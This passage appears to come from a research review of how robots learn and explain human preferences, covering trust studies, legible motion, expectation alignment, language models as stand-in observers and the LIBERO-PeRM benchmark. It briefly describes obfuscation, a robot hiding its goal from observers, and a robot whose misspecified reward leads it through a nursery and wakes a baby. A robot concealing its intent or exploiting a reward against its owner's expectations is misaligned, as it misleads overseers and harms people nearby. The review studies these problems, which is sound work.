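The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person taught well, assumes that irrelevant features have a weight near zero, and discards its estimates for the features the person neglected. It then focuses its questions on the neglected features. In simulation, this method did up to 30.8% better than standard comparison-based learning when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, both the new starting estimate and the explanations significantly improved what the robot learned, and each made the other more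 effective.

A robot's explanation should also depend on what the listener already knows. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) describes a family teaching a robot to set the table. On Monday, one person teaches it where the cutlery goes, and on Thursday, another corrects the position of the mug. When the first person returns, they waste time teaching the mug's position again.

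This matters because a well-informed teacher can be very efficient. A robot that picks its own comparison doesn't know what the answer will be, so on average it can learn at most one bit, enough to rule out half the possibilities. A teacher who knows the answer can choose a comparison that rules out three-quarters of them, which gives the robot two bits. But if the robot has already learned this from somebody else, the same comparison teaches it nothing.

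The robot in this study keeps an estimate of what each teacher thinks the robot knows. It then picks a pair of movements, with the better one marked, to correct the teacher's biggest error. Mirenzi and Admoni compared this robot with one that summarised its overall belief and one that gave no information.

In the study, 101 people took turns with a simulated partner to teach a robot. The robot that corrected participants' misconceptions ended up closer to the true preferences than the robot that gave a summary or the one that stayed silent. When the researchers counted only the progress made in participants' own turns, it did better than the silent robot but not the one that gave a summary. The study therefore supports giving some information more strongly than it supports tailoring explanations to the listener.

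### Whether shared values lead to trust and better results

Much of this work assumes that a robot will be a better partner if it adopts its user's values. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in two experiments with a simulated military search.

Participants searched 40 buildings for gunmen. At each one, a drone estimated the danger and a software agent recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first, but the participant made the final decision. The robot protected the participant but took about 15 seconds to deploy, so the choice was between health and time.

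Each participant worked with three versions of the agent. One had fixed values. Another learned the participant's values and used them to predict their behaviour, but kept its own values when making recommendations. The third also adopted the participant's values as its own. None of the versions explained what it had learned.

In the first experiment, with 30 people, the agent started with a good estimate of what similar people wanted, based on earlier data. In the second, with 24 people, it started with no such information. The table compares the agent whose values were fixed with the one that adapted.

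| | Good starting estimate, fixed | Good starting estimate, adaptive | No starting estimate, fixed | No starting estimate, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Workload | 36.9 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

Adapting to a person's values greatly increased trust when the agent started without a good estimate of them, but made almost no difference when it already had one. In the first experiment, people were slightly less willing to rely on the adaptive agent in future, perhaps because its changes made it harder to predict. Learning a person's values without acting on them didn't help much, and the agent that did this had an average trust score of 0.45 in the second experiment.

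Neither experiment found a significant difference in team performance. Participants could see the drone's estimate and often made good decisions whatever the agent recommended. In the second experiment, they felt they had performed better with the adaptive agent, so neither their trust nor their impression reliably reflected how well the team performed.

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) found that a mismatch in values reduced trust only when the risk was high. The paper's simulation shows why this might happen. Being hurt takes away 10 points of health, and sending in the armoured robot takes away 10 points of time. A user might weight health at 0.7 and time at 0.3, while the agent weights each at 0.5.

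If the chance of a threat is 90%, going in unprotected has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.3 for the user, and waiting for the armoured robot has a loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the user wants to wait. For the agent, the losses are 4.5 and 5, so it recommends going in. If the chance of a threat is 10%, both prefer to go in, and the user has no reason to notice that their values differ. A dangerous mission has more buildings where a threat is likely and the two disagree.

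This finding comes entirely from simulated people, and the simulation assumes that trust rises when a recommendation turns out well by the user's standards. The human experiment in the same paper had threats in 23 of the 40 buildings and no low-risk version. It also appears to be the second experiment from the 2023 paper, since it has the same number of participants and identical results. The evidence from people therefore shows that adapting can help at high risk, but not that a mismatch is harmless at low risk.

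A household robot might decide when to explain what it has learned about its owner according to how much harm a mistake could cause. If it has misjudged how much the owner values speed, the owner may not care while it is carrying a cushion, but would probably want to know before it carries hot soup past a child.

### When the explanation is wrong

In the scout game and the mug study, software filled in fixed sentences with the estimates the robot used to plan or learn, so the sentences could be wrong only if the estimates were wrong. A language model that writes its own explanation may give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with what the robot did, even if the estimates are accurate.

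An explanation that accurately reports the robot's estimate can still mislead a teacher if the estimate is wrong. Suppose the robot in the mug study had named the laptop when the person had neglected the distance from people. The person would have concentrated on the laptop and probably paid less attention to everything else, because participants' demonstrations varied more on the features the robot hadn't named. The robot would also have treated the original demonstrations as reliable evidence about the distance from people, and could have concluded that it didn't matter. This might be worse than asking for demonstrations with no explanation. Merker and colleagues didn't test this, because the explanation in their study always named the right feature.

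The filter for irrelevant features could cause a mistake that is harder to notice. It selects features based on what a typical person would consider necessary, so it may remove something that matters only to this owner. If the owner doesn't want coffee carried over the fruit bowl, the robot might never ask about it.

Owners can tell whether a robot is right that they like mugs near the edge of the table, but they can't check its claim that it is unsure about the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest showing people the intended behaviour alongside the name of the feature, which could clear up the ambiguity about distance. If owners could also watch what the robot currently does, they could compare that with its explanation.

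## Modelling what a person expects a robot to do

A robot can explain itself after surprising someone, but avoiding the surprise is often better. To do that, it has to predict what the person expects it to do. Those expectations depend on the person's beliefs about the robot, some of which will be wrong.

The Fetch, a wheeled robot that picks things up and carries them, is a simple example. Its design requires it to tuck in its arms and crouch before it drives. Someone who has asked for a block from another table may wonder what the robot is doing if they don't know this, but someone who does will ignore it.

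### Explicable, legible and predictable behaviour

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, use the Fetch to illustrate several properties of a robot's behaviour:

- Explicability is how close the robot's plan is to what an observer expected, given a known goal. An onlooker who knows where the block should go expects the robot to pick it up and drive off. Tucking and crouching add two steps that seem needless.
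- Legibility is how early and clearly the robot's behaviour reveals its goal. Suppose the block could be going to a table on the left or one on the right. Crouching reveals nothing, because the robot crouches before every trip. One step to the left makes the goal clear.
- Predictability is how far the start of a plan narrows down the ways the robot might finish it. Suppose there is only one table, and the robot can go around either side of the room to reach it. After one step to the left, the onlooker can guess the rest of the route.

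A robot can also hide its goal, which researchers call obfuscation. If the Fetch drives straight ahead and stays equally far from both tables, an observer can't tell which one it will choose.

Researchers use these terms differently. In work on how robot arms move, predictable motion is the motion a person would expect if they already knew the goal, according to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025). This sense of "predictability", which Sinha and colleagues also use, is closer to explicability in the list above.

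*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) credits Dragan and colleagues with first separating legible from predictable motion. They modelled the observer with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | goal) · P(goal)

Suppose an arm could be reaching for a mug on the left or a jug on the right, and both seem equally likely at first. If it starts straight ahead, which fits both goals equally well, the probability that it is reaching for the mug stays at 50%. If it swings left, and that movement is four times as likely when reaching for the mug as when reaching for the jug, the probability rises to 80%.

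Legible motion therefore tends to be exaggerated. Earlier studies found that it can make people feel safer and more comfortable, and trust the robot more. But the arm takes a longer path, and someone who already knows it is fetching the mug may find the swing odd. Sinha and colleagues consider it an open question whether today's large robot models can produce legible or predictable motion.

The Fetch has to crouch before driving, so it can only become more explicable by changing what the onlooker expects, for example by mentioning that it needs to crouch. It first has to recognise that the onlooker doesn't know this. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) argues that a planner needs a second-order theory of mind for this kind of problem. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, and "second-order" here means that those beliefs are about the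 robot itself.

### An objective written for a different robot

People also rely on what they believe about the robot when they tell it what to do. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) treat a reward function as a means to an outcome. The person imagines how the robot would behave if it maximised a particular reward, and chooses one that seems to produce the outcome they want. If the robot's abilities differ from what the person imagined, it may maximise the same reward in a way they never intended.

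Suppose an owner wants a robot to take a mug from the kitchen to the living room. The robot could go along the hall or through the nursery, where a baby is asleep. The owner thinks the nursery's raised doorsill would stop the robot, so they believe the hall is the only possible route. They give the robot 10 points for arriving and subtract 1 point for every metre it travels. They expect it to take the four-metre hall route and score 6. But the robot's wheels can get over the doorsill, and the nursery route is only two metres long and scores 8, so the robot goes through the nursery.

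The owner could have subtracted 100 points for entering the nursery. They had no reason to, because they thought it was impossible.

Mechergui and Sreedharan define this kind of mistake using two models of the task. D_H describes the robot as the person imagines it, and D_R describes the robot as it actually is. Both specify the possible states, the available actions and where each action leads.

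An expectation is a triple (S, relation, k) that sets a bound, k, on how often the robot is in a set of states S, with later visits counting for less. "Stay out of the nursery" is ({nursery}, =, 0), and "get to the living room" is ({living room}, >, 0). The researchers assume that many expectations can be written this way, but not that people think in these terms.

They then define two conditions for a reward function R:

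- R is human-sufficient if every policy that the person thinks the robot might choose satisfies all their expectations in D_H.
- A human-sufficient R is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for R in D_R violates at least one of those expectations.

The owner's reward meets both conditions. The robot should then aim for an expectation-aligned policy, which satisfies all the expectations given what the real robot can do. If no such policy exists, the robot should recognise that.

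The researchers also prove that sometimes no reward function suits both the imagined robot and the real one. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the person believes the reverse. Rewarding the switch that the person believes is safe sends the real robot to the unsafe state. Rewarding the other switch would send it to the safe state, but the person would think this was a mistake.

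This proof works only if the reward depends on which switch the robot presses. If the person could reward the robot for reaching the safe state, the same reward would work whichever switch led there. The nursery is an easier case of this kind, where a suitable reward exists but the owner doesn't know they need it.

### When the robot asks and when it gives up

The researchers' algorithm infers from the reward what the person might have expected. It handles only forbidden states, which the robot must avoid, and goals, which it must visit. It assumes that the robot already knows D_H and that the person expects the robot to choose an optimal policy.

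1. The robot lists every state that no optimal policy visits in D_H. Any forbidden state must be on this list, because the person would have rejected a reward that led the imagined robot there.
2. It lists every state that all optimal policies visit in D_H. Any goal must be on this list.
3. Using D_R, it looks for a policy that avoids every possibly forbidden state and visits every possible goal. If it finds one, it follows it without asking anything.
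4. If it doesn't, it picks out states that cause the conflict and asks "do I need to avoid this?" or "do I need to visit this?" A yes becomes a firm rule, and a no removes the state from the list. The robot then searches again.

The process ends when the robot finds a policy, when no policy can satisfy the firm rules, or when the robot has no states left to ask about. It always ends if the number of states is finite, since at worst the robot asks about all of them.

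In the home as the owner imagines it, every optimal policy uses the hall and none enters the nursery. The nursery may therefore be forbidden, and the hall and living room may be goals. The real robot can use the hall, so it does so without asking and avoids waking the baby, even though the owner never mentioned the nursery.

Now suppose a laundry rack blocks the hall. The robot can reach the living room only through the nursery, so it can't satisfy both lists. It asks whether it needs to go through the hall and whether it needs to avoid the nursery. If the owner says neither matters today, the robot goes through the nursery. If the owner says to keep out of the nursery, no plan works, so the robot should report that it can't deliver the mug.

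The robot carries out each search with a linear program, which finds the best value of a weighted sum within a set of limits. In step 3, it minimises a total of penalties, d:

minimise Σ d(s), where d(s) = x(s) for each possibly forbidden state and x(s) + d(s) > 0 for each possible goal

Here x(s) is how often the real robot would visit state s. If every penalty can be 0, the robot has found a suitable policy. Otherwise, the states with positive penalties are the ones to ask about. The paper prints the condition for goals with "≥ 0", which would hold even if the robot never visited them, so a working version presumably requires some small positive amount. The program also leaves out the original reward, so it doesn't favour the quicker of two acceptable routes.

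Because the method is cautious, the robot never mentions the shortcut when the hall is clear, even if the nursery is empty and the owner would be pleased to get the mug sooner. If the owner already expects little of the robot, this silence helps to keep that expectation low. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) describes underestimating a robot as a failure that reinforces itself. People who expect little of a robot use it less, so they don't find out what it can do.

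### Tests in grid worlds

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes. The robot had to reach a goal square and avoid some randomly chosen squares. The simulated user had a slightly wrong idea of the grid. The table gives the average results for the largest grid of each kind.

| What the simulated user got wrong | Grid | Questions the robot asked | Time taken | Expectations violated by inverse reward design |
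|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know about a moving walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 seconds | 3.6 |
| Where the obstacles were | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 seconds | 6.0 |
| Which doors the robot could use | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 225 seconds | 1.0 |
| Where the different kinds of terrain were | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 133 seconds | 1.3 |
| Which paths through a maze were open | 9 × 9 | 7.50 | 35 seconds | 1.4 |

Inverse reward design, the method in the last column, tries to infer the reward a person really wanted from the reward they wrote. The researchers used a simplified version without this inference. It gave a high reward to every possible goal and a negative reward to every possibly forbidden state, then planned with those rewards. This took less than a second, not counting the time to find the states, but it violated expectations in almost all cases.

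Expectation alignment violated none. However, inverse reward design had no way to ask questions, so the comparison mostly shows that asking helps when the robot can't satisfy everything the person might have meant. It doesn't show how the original version would have performed. The researchers also tried minimax-regret querying, an older method that does ask questions, but it solved no problems within its 30-minute limit.

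The perfect score also follows from the assumptions. The robot had an exact copy of the user's mistaken beliefs. No people took part, and software answered the robot's questions from the correct list of goals and forbidden squares. Fourteen questions is few for a grid of 121 squares, but more than most people would want to answer about one task.

The number of tests is also unclear. The researchers describe five random layouts for each grid size, but averages such as 14.25 and 4.44 can't come from five whole numbers.

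People also don't always foresee the best policy. An appendix extends the method to users who are more likely to expect good policies than bad ones. The robot must then treat a state as possibly forbidden if at least one plausible policy avoids it, and as a possible goal if at least one visits it. This makes both lists longer and would probably lead to more questions.

### Where the robot's model of the person comes from

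The robot can avoid the nursery only because it knows what the owner believes about the doorsill. If it wrongly assumes the owner knows the robot can get over it, then the nursery is the best route in its model of the owner's beliefs. The robot therefore concludes that the owner meant it to go that way, and it wakes the baby without asking first.

In a small enough task, researchers can write the model of the person by hand. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) had people teach a virtual learner one of only 24 possible rules for sorting cards into two bins. Like Mirenzi and Admoni's robot, the learner kept track of what its teacher thought it knew, but it also allowed for confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes. When it detected a misunderstanding, it told the teacher which rule it thought they were teaching and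 which alternative it hadn't yet ruled out. In results from 30 people, the cards teachers chose were significantly more informative with this learner.

Another option is to learn people's reactions from data. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) describes a statistical model that predicts how competent and intentional a robot will seem to people as it moves around. Using the model to generate alternatives to clumsy navigation improved the robot's perceived competence by 83%.

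Both systems are specialised, but a household robot would need to estimate what its owner believes about its wheels, vision, grip and much else, which no one could write down in advance. A language model has at least been trained on a lot of text about what people know and assume, so researchers have tried using one to stand in for the person watching the robot.

### GPT-4 as a stand-in for an onlooker

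Verma and colleagues ran the best-known test of this idea on robots in late 2023, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They wrote 20 situations, one for each combination of four behaviours and five settings. The behaviours were explicability, legibility, predictability and obfuscation. The settings were:

- the Fetch carrying a block
- a rover crossing a grid with blocked paths
- a grid whose designer can add obstacles to influence the robot's route
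- a search-and-rescue robot delivering medical kits
- a robot handling packages at a port

Each situation described the robot, its goal, what the observer knew and what the robot did. The model had to judge, for example, whether the observer would find the behaviour explicable, and then choose the reason from three options. In the main study, 100 people answered the same questions, with 20 people for each setting.

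Participants' answers matched the researchers' on about 71% of the yes-or-no questions. Agreement averaged 80% on legibility and 83% on predictability, but 44% on explicability. In the scene where the Fetch robot tucks its arms and crouches, 6 of the 20 participants judged the plan inexplicable. After reading in the next question that the plan was inexplicable, 17 of the 20 chose the tucking as the reason.

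The answer key therefore records what the researchers thought an onlooker would find odd, and actual onlookers often disagreed. A language model that gave the same answer as the 14 would have lost a point, even though it would have represented onlookers better.

GPT-4 did well at first, beating GPT-3.5 on three of the four behaviours and tying with it on predictability. The paper gives their scores only in charts, but it also reports a statistical comparison in which GPT-4 differed from the human participants by 0.04 and from the answer key by 0.3. If those figures are differences in the share of correct answers, GPT-4 got about 14 of the 20 right, close to the human average.

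Participants also read GPT-4's explanations and mostly agreed with them, with average ratings from 3.47 to 4.23 out of 5 for the four behaviours. The exception was the explanation for the crouching robot, which they rated 2.4. GPT-4 wrongly wrote that the block was already in the right place, and it didn't mention the crouch.

### Three tests that GPT-4 failed

The researchers then changed the situations to find out whether GPT-4 was reasoning about the observer.

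The first test added irrelevant context. In one situation, the robot wore a label reading "Not a Legible Agent", but other details made the label irrelevant to what the observer could work out. GPT-4's scores fell on all four behaviours.

The test of inconsistent beliefs added a sentence saying that the observer couldn't see the robot, and offered "can't say" as an answer. This was now the correct answer in all 20 situations, since nobody can judge whether a movement is legible without seeing it. GPT-4 answered one of them correctly.

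The conviction test repeated each question 10 times. GPT-4 kept switching between yes and no, and GPT-3.5 often gave irrelevant replies. The main version used a temperature of 2, the highest setting for randomness, so some switching was inevitable. Robot developers would normally choose a much lower setting.

To see how people handle such changes, the researchers showed videos of a real Fetch to 20 more participants. With the ordinary video, 90% found the robot's movement legible, and 85% did when it had a label too small to read. When the researchers blurred the video to make the robot hard to see, 75% correctly chose "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that accepts images failed with the blurred video. In three of four attempts, it answered that it couldn't see the robot clearly but still judged the movement legible.

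Verma and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's apparent theory of mind was an illusion. Their evidence that people are more robust comes from only one of the 20 situations, but the gap is large, at 75% compared with 1 in 20.

### Whether newer models do better

Nobody appears to have published results for newer models on the 20 situations. Related tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some of the weaknesses have shrunk while others remain.

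de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. All four passed the standard test of whether someone will act on a false belief, and all but Grok-3-mini had a perfect score on a harder version about what one person believes another believes.

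The researchers also wrote 14 altered stories, so that the models couldn't rely on examples they had seen in training. On ten of these, the reasoning models scored between 85% and 100%, while Claude scored 70% with its reasoning switched off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude first answered that Jake would believe the label, but corrected itself when asked why. Irrelevant or misleading details affected the reasoning models much less than they had affected GPT-4.

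On the other four stories, GPT-5 got half credit for two and the other models got no credit. In one of the four, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. That answer got no credit, apparently because the flower is in plain view and Adu would see it on coming back into the room. The researchers suggest that this is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene.

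GPT-4 had failed when the observer couldn't see the robot, and these newer models failed when someone could see the flower. Both times, the model had to work out what a person could see, which a robot needs to know to predict what that person will expect. The stories weren't about robots, though, and four are too few to measure how common the problem is. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since then.

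Models still have difficulty when they are given images. *SocialNav-SUB* (2025) asked vision-language models about scenes in which a robot moves among people. The best model's answers often matched people's, but a simpler rule-based method did better.

Answering questions about beliefs and planning actions to change them may be different abilities. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to give other agents particular beliefs through actions rather than conversation. This resembles legibility when the belief is true and obfuscation when it is false. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants, although changes in context affected it more than they affected them. Failing a question about beliefs predicted failing the matching task for some models, but not for GPT-5. A model's mistakes about Adu's flower may therefore be weak evidence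 of whether it could plan a legible route.

### Predicting how an interaction feels

An observer also reacts emotionally, and a robot that is easy to understand can still be unsettling. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, read conversations between a robot and 25 older adults and estimate how each person had rated the experience.

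The models' estimates of enjoyment correlated with people's own ratings at 0.46 to 0.72. The models were also consistent, and Claude's repeated ratings were almost identical, unlike GPT-4's answers in the conviction test, although the temperature here was only 0.1.

The models' ratings were consistent but wrong about how strange the conversation felt. Their comfort ratings had correlations of −0.44 to −0.67 with people's own comfort scores, which the researchers calculated by reversing people's ratings of strangeness. The models tended to give higher comfort ratings to the people who had felt less comfortable.

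Lockwood and colleagues think the models mistook engagement for comfort. That is possible, but a model that simply couldn't detect discomfort should score near 0, not well below it. A mistake in reversing the human ratings would also produce this pattern. The average comfort rating was exactly 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so it would be the same with or without the mistake.

A small follow-up supports the more modest conclusion that models underestimate strangeness. Four lab members talked with a robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rated the conversation's strangeness 3.5 on average, while Claude's average rating was 1.25.

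Models seem to do better when they judge a described scene as outside observers. Lockwood and colleagues report correlations of 0.82 to 0.83 from an earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024). That study also found that models rated robots too favourably and interpreted video poorly.

### Using the stand-in as a critic

A model that isn't fully reliable can still be a useful observer if people check the result. In *The Robot's Inner Critic*, Lim, Yoon and Park (2026) use a vision-language model to criticise a robot's gestures before anyone sees them. The robot performs a gesture in a simulator, and the model examines still images of it. For instance, if the robot is waving but its wrist doesn't move, the model identifies the faulty step and proposes a change. The system tries three new joint positions, has the model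 score each out of 10, and keeps searching until one scores at least 8.

In a study with five robots and 20 situations, people preferred the resulting behaviour to that of earlier methods and found it more appropriate. This shows that the complete system produces better gestures, but not that the model's scores match people's opinions. An inaccurate score does little harm here, because the robot is still in a simulator.

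The case of the owner with the sleeping baby is harder because the robot would have to guess a specific false belief the owner holds about its wheels. None of these studies tests that. A language model could still help by suggesting several things the owner might believe. The robot could then run the expectation alignment algorithm once for each belief and ask the owner about the doorsill only if the resulting routes differ.

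## Scoring task success and preference satisfaction separately

Task success rate doesn't show whether a robot did the job the way its owner wanted, so researchers need a second score. *LIBERO-PeRM*, a benchmark from October 2026, provides both scores. It extends LIBERO, a popular set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, and covers 37 single preferences and 18 pairs.

The edit distances described earlier also measure more than task success, but they compare plans, which don't record how fast the arm moved or where it gripped the mug.

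### Three kinds of preference about a mug

The benchmark groups preferences by the part of the job they affect. The researchers explain the groups with the instruction "put the mug on the table":

- A motion preference concerns the robot's path or speed. If the user wants it to avoid a particular area of the table, the arm and the mug have to stay clear of that area throughout.
- A skill preference concerns how the robot performs one step. If the user wants the handle to face outward, the robot has to turn the mug as it puts it down.
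- A user profile is background information that affects which object or place the robot chooses. If the user likes to protect table surfaces, the robot should put the mug on a coaster.

There are 8 motion preferences, 14 skill preferences and 15 profiles. Most are simple, such as moving slowly, picking things up by the handle or preferring canned food.

Each of the 312 tasks combines an instruction and a scene, with or without a preference. Of these, 100 test single preferences, 100 test how learning changes with more data, 64 test combinations of preferences and 48 test conflicts between them.

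Some preferences in the profiles are arguably part of the task's goal. If someone who likes sweet drinks asks for a drink, their taste determines what the robot should fetch. In one profile, the person wants a double portion, which changes how much food ends up on the plate.

### Generating demonstrations and scores

To learn what difference a preference makes, a robot needs demonstrations of a task with and without it. Recording thousands by hand would be slow, so software generates nearly all of them:

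1. A vision-language model adapts the scene if necessary. For someone who prefers red objects, it may add a red object of the same type as the original, so that the robot has a choice. Motion and skill preferences don't change the scene.
2. The model writes two plans, one that follows the preference and one that doesn't take it into account.
3. The software carries out both plans using a library of skills. A person demonstrates each skill once, and a motion planner produces many variations from different starting positions. A profile changes the plan, a skill preference substitutes another skill, such as gripping the handle, and a motion preference changes the path.

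Scoring depends on the type of preference. For motion, software calculates quantities such as the arm's distance from the stove. For skills, the software checks key positions, and a vision-language model inspects images to see, for example, whether the gripper is holding the handle. For profiles, the software checks which objects the robot handled.

Each attempt then receives a satisfaction level of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1. The researchers set the boundaries between levels using trajectory statistics and their own inspection, but the paper doesn't list the boundaries.

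The image checks may be the least reliable part. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how accurately 13 models could classify 2,197 recorded robot attempts as successes or failures. The best model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact between parts, and the models tended to classify attempts as successes when the evidence was ambiguous.

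Telling whether a gripper is touching a mug's handle or its body also requires judging contact. *LIBERO-PeRM* partly guards against errors by combining the images with position data and re-evaluating attempts on which independent judgements disagree. People also reviewed a sample of the demonstrations and labels, and initially disagreed about 11.8% of the time.

Finally, 15 people rated the preferences and demonstrations out of 10. The average was 8.35 for how plausible the preferences were in a real home and 9.11 for how closely the demonstrations resembled the way a person would do the task. Participants found motion preferences the most plausible, at 9.25, and profiles the least, at 7.73. These averages can hide odd cases, such as the preference for throwing an object instead of placing it. The survey didn't measure whether participants agreed with the satisfaction levels, so it doesn't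 show that an attempt with a higher level would please someone more.

### Why two averages are not enough

Suppose that in 100 attempts, a robot completes its task 90 times and honours the user's preference 50 times, including in any failed attempts. It does both in only 40 attempts if all 10 failed attempts honoured the preference, and in 50 if none of them did.

For a success rate p and a satisfaction rate q, the share that achieves both must lie in this range:

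max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share achieving both ≤ min(p, q)

If the average rates of task success and preference satisfaction are both 50%, the share of attempts that achieve both could be anything from zero to 50%. An attempt can easily satisfy a preference and still fail the task. For example, a robot that should move slowly can do so the whole time without picking up the mug.

*LIBERO-PeRM* avoids this problem by counting satisfaction only when the task succeeds:

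preference satisfaction = (1/N) · Σ (success × satisfaction level)

Here N is the number of attempts, and success is 1 or 0 for each. The score can't exceed the task success rate. Dividing the score by the success rate gives the average satisfaction among successful attempts.

The four levels bring back some ambiguity, though. A score of 50% could mean that half the attempts fully satisfied the preference, or that two-thirds reached level 3/4 and none did better. The paper reports only averages, so readers can't tell how many attempts reached each level.

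Preference benchmarks could report such results more clearly by splitting their successes, as the safety benchmark *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. *SafeStage* describes a robot that moves a coffee can onto a plate as instructed, but knocks over a bottle that was resting on the can. The benchmark splits the task success rate into safe and unsafe success rates, which add up to the total. The paper also warns that a robot can have a low rate of safety violations simply because it rarely does anything.

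### Following preferences without training on them

The researchers first tested six VLAs without training them on any of the preferences. Each prompt stated the task and then the preference. The table gives task success first and preference satisfaction second, both as percentages.

| Model | No preference, success only | User profile | Skill | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2 | 3.92 / 3.92 | 64.10 / 3.20 | 70.00 / 7.30 |
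| π0-fast | 86.88 | 17.65 / 17.65 | 73.08 / 18.27 | 80.00 / 27.60 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 19.12 / 19.12 | 100.00 / 25.00 | 97.50 / 24.38 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3 | 9.80 / 9.80 | 76.92 / 11.54 | 90.00 / 20.70 |
| SmolVLA | 60.0 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 16.67 / 4.17 |
| UniVLA | 80.8 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 71.79 / 3.59 | 90.00 / 10.17 |

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded at every skill task and scored 25% for satisfaction. That doesn't necessarily mean it followed one preference in four. Its satisfaction scores for motion and skill are both exactly a quarter of its success rates, so the likeliest explanation is that every successful attempt received level 1/4. If so, π0.5 never fully satisfied a motion or skill preference, and earned its 25% by doing the tasks in its usual way.

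For user profiles, the benchmark's largest group of preferences, each model's task success and preference satisfaction scores were identical in this test. The success check apparently required the preferred object, so a robot that brought the wrong drink failed on both.

Some models also became much worse at the task when given a preference. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 91.2% without a preference to 64.10% with a skill preference. The longer prompt may have caused this drop, since the model had not been trained on prompts in this form.

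The paper also gives a combined score for all three types, but it is hard to interpret. For four of the six models, combined satisfaction is higher than satisfaction for any single type, so it can't be an average of the three.

### What training changed

The researchers then trained π0.5 on the demonstrations using LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained one version only on the preference tasks and another on a mixture of those and ordinary LIBERO tasks.

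| Type of task (success / satisfaction, %) | No preference training | Preference tasks only | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference, success only | 97.6 | Not reported | 91.00 |
| Motion | 97.50 / 24.38 | 90.00 / 85.37 | 66.88 / 66.06 |
| Skill | 100.00 / 25.00 | 78.86 / 76.67 | 89.29 / 89.29 |
| User profile, satisfaction only | 19.12 | 85.22 | 91.33 |
| Preference conveyed in context | Not reported | 44.00 / 42.64 | 72.83 / 70.07 |

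Training made a large difference. Across all three types, the version trained only on preferences had a success rate of 84.96% and a satisfaction score of 82.48%, a gap of 2.48 percentage points. For every 100 attempts, each success without full satisfaction widens the gap by at least 0.25 points, so at most about 10% of attempts can have succeeded without full satisfaction. At least 75% must have achieved both.

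However, the robot had practised these tasks with the same preferences and layouts. Only the objects' starting positions changed, and only slightly. The researchers repeated the evaluation 10 times but trained each version only once, so the results don't show how much performance might vary if the training were repeated.

The two scores also help explain why mixed training did worse on motion. Satisfaction fell from 85.37% to 66.06%, mostly because the robot failed at the task more often. Success fell to 66.88%, so almost every successful attempt still satisfied the preference.

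A third version was first trained on ordinary tasks and then on preference tasks. Its success rate on tasks without a preference was 52.33%, compared with 91.00% for mixed training, so the second stage seems to have erased much of what it learned in the first. An owner would notice the failures when asking for something without saying how to do it.

The last row of the table covers prompts that work the preference into the surrounding wording. In one, the robot has to move a mug that "just came out of the microwave" and should infer that it needs to use the handle. Mixed training helped a great deal on these prompts, but some of them keep the key words of the preference, so the score combines easy cases with ones that need inference. Other prompts have more than one reasonable reading. "Guests will use them immediately" is supposed to mean that the robot should hurry, but a host might also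 want it to arrange things neatly.

### New layouts and combined preferences

When the objects were in a new layout, the version trained only on preferences succeeded 37.49% of the time, with a satisfaction score of 28.36%. Satisfaction fell mostly because the robot failed the task. Even when it succeeded, it followed preferences less well, especially for user profiles, and average satisfaction among these attempts fell from 97% to 76%.

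Results remained poor when both the layout and the task were new. For the same total number of demonstrations, spreading them across more layouts helped more than repeating them in fewer. Adding demonstrations of the same tasks without a preference also helped, perhaps because comparing the two kinds showed what the preference changed.

The robot also had difficulty combining preferences. After learning two preferences separately, it scored 25.0% on both task success and preference satisfaction when it had to follow them together.

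Results were worse on the reverse test, which required separating preferences that had been learned together. For example, a robot that has learned to move a mug slowly by the handle, and also to move it slowly with no rule about the grip, could work out what "by the handle" means by comparing the two. On this test, π0.5 completed the task 37.5% of the time but scored zero for preference satisfaction. It may have learned each pair of preferences as a single way of moving, without learning what each preference contributed.

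### When two wishes conflict

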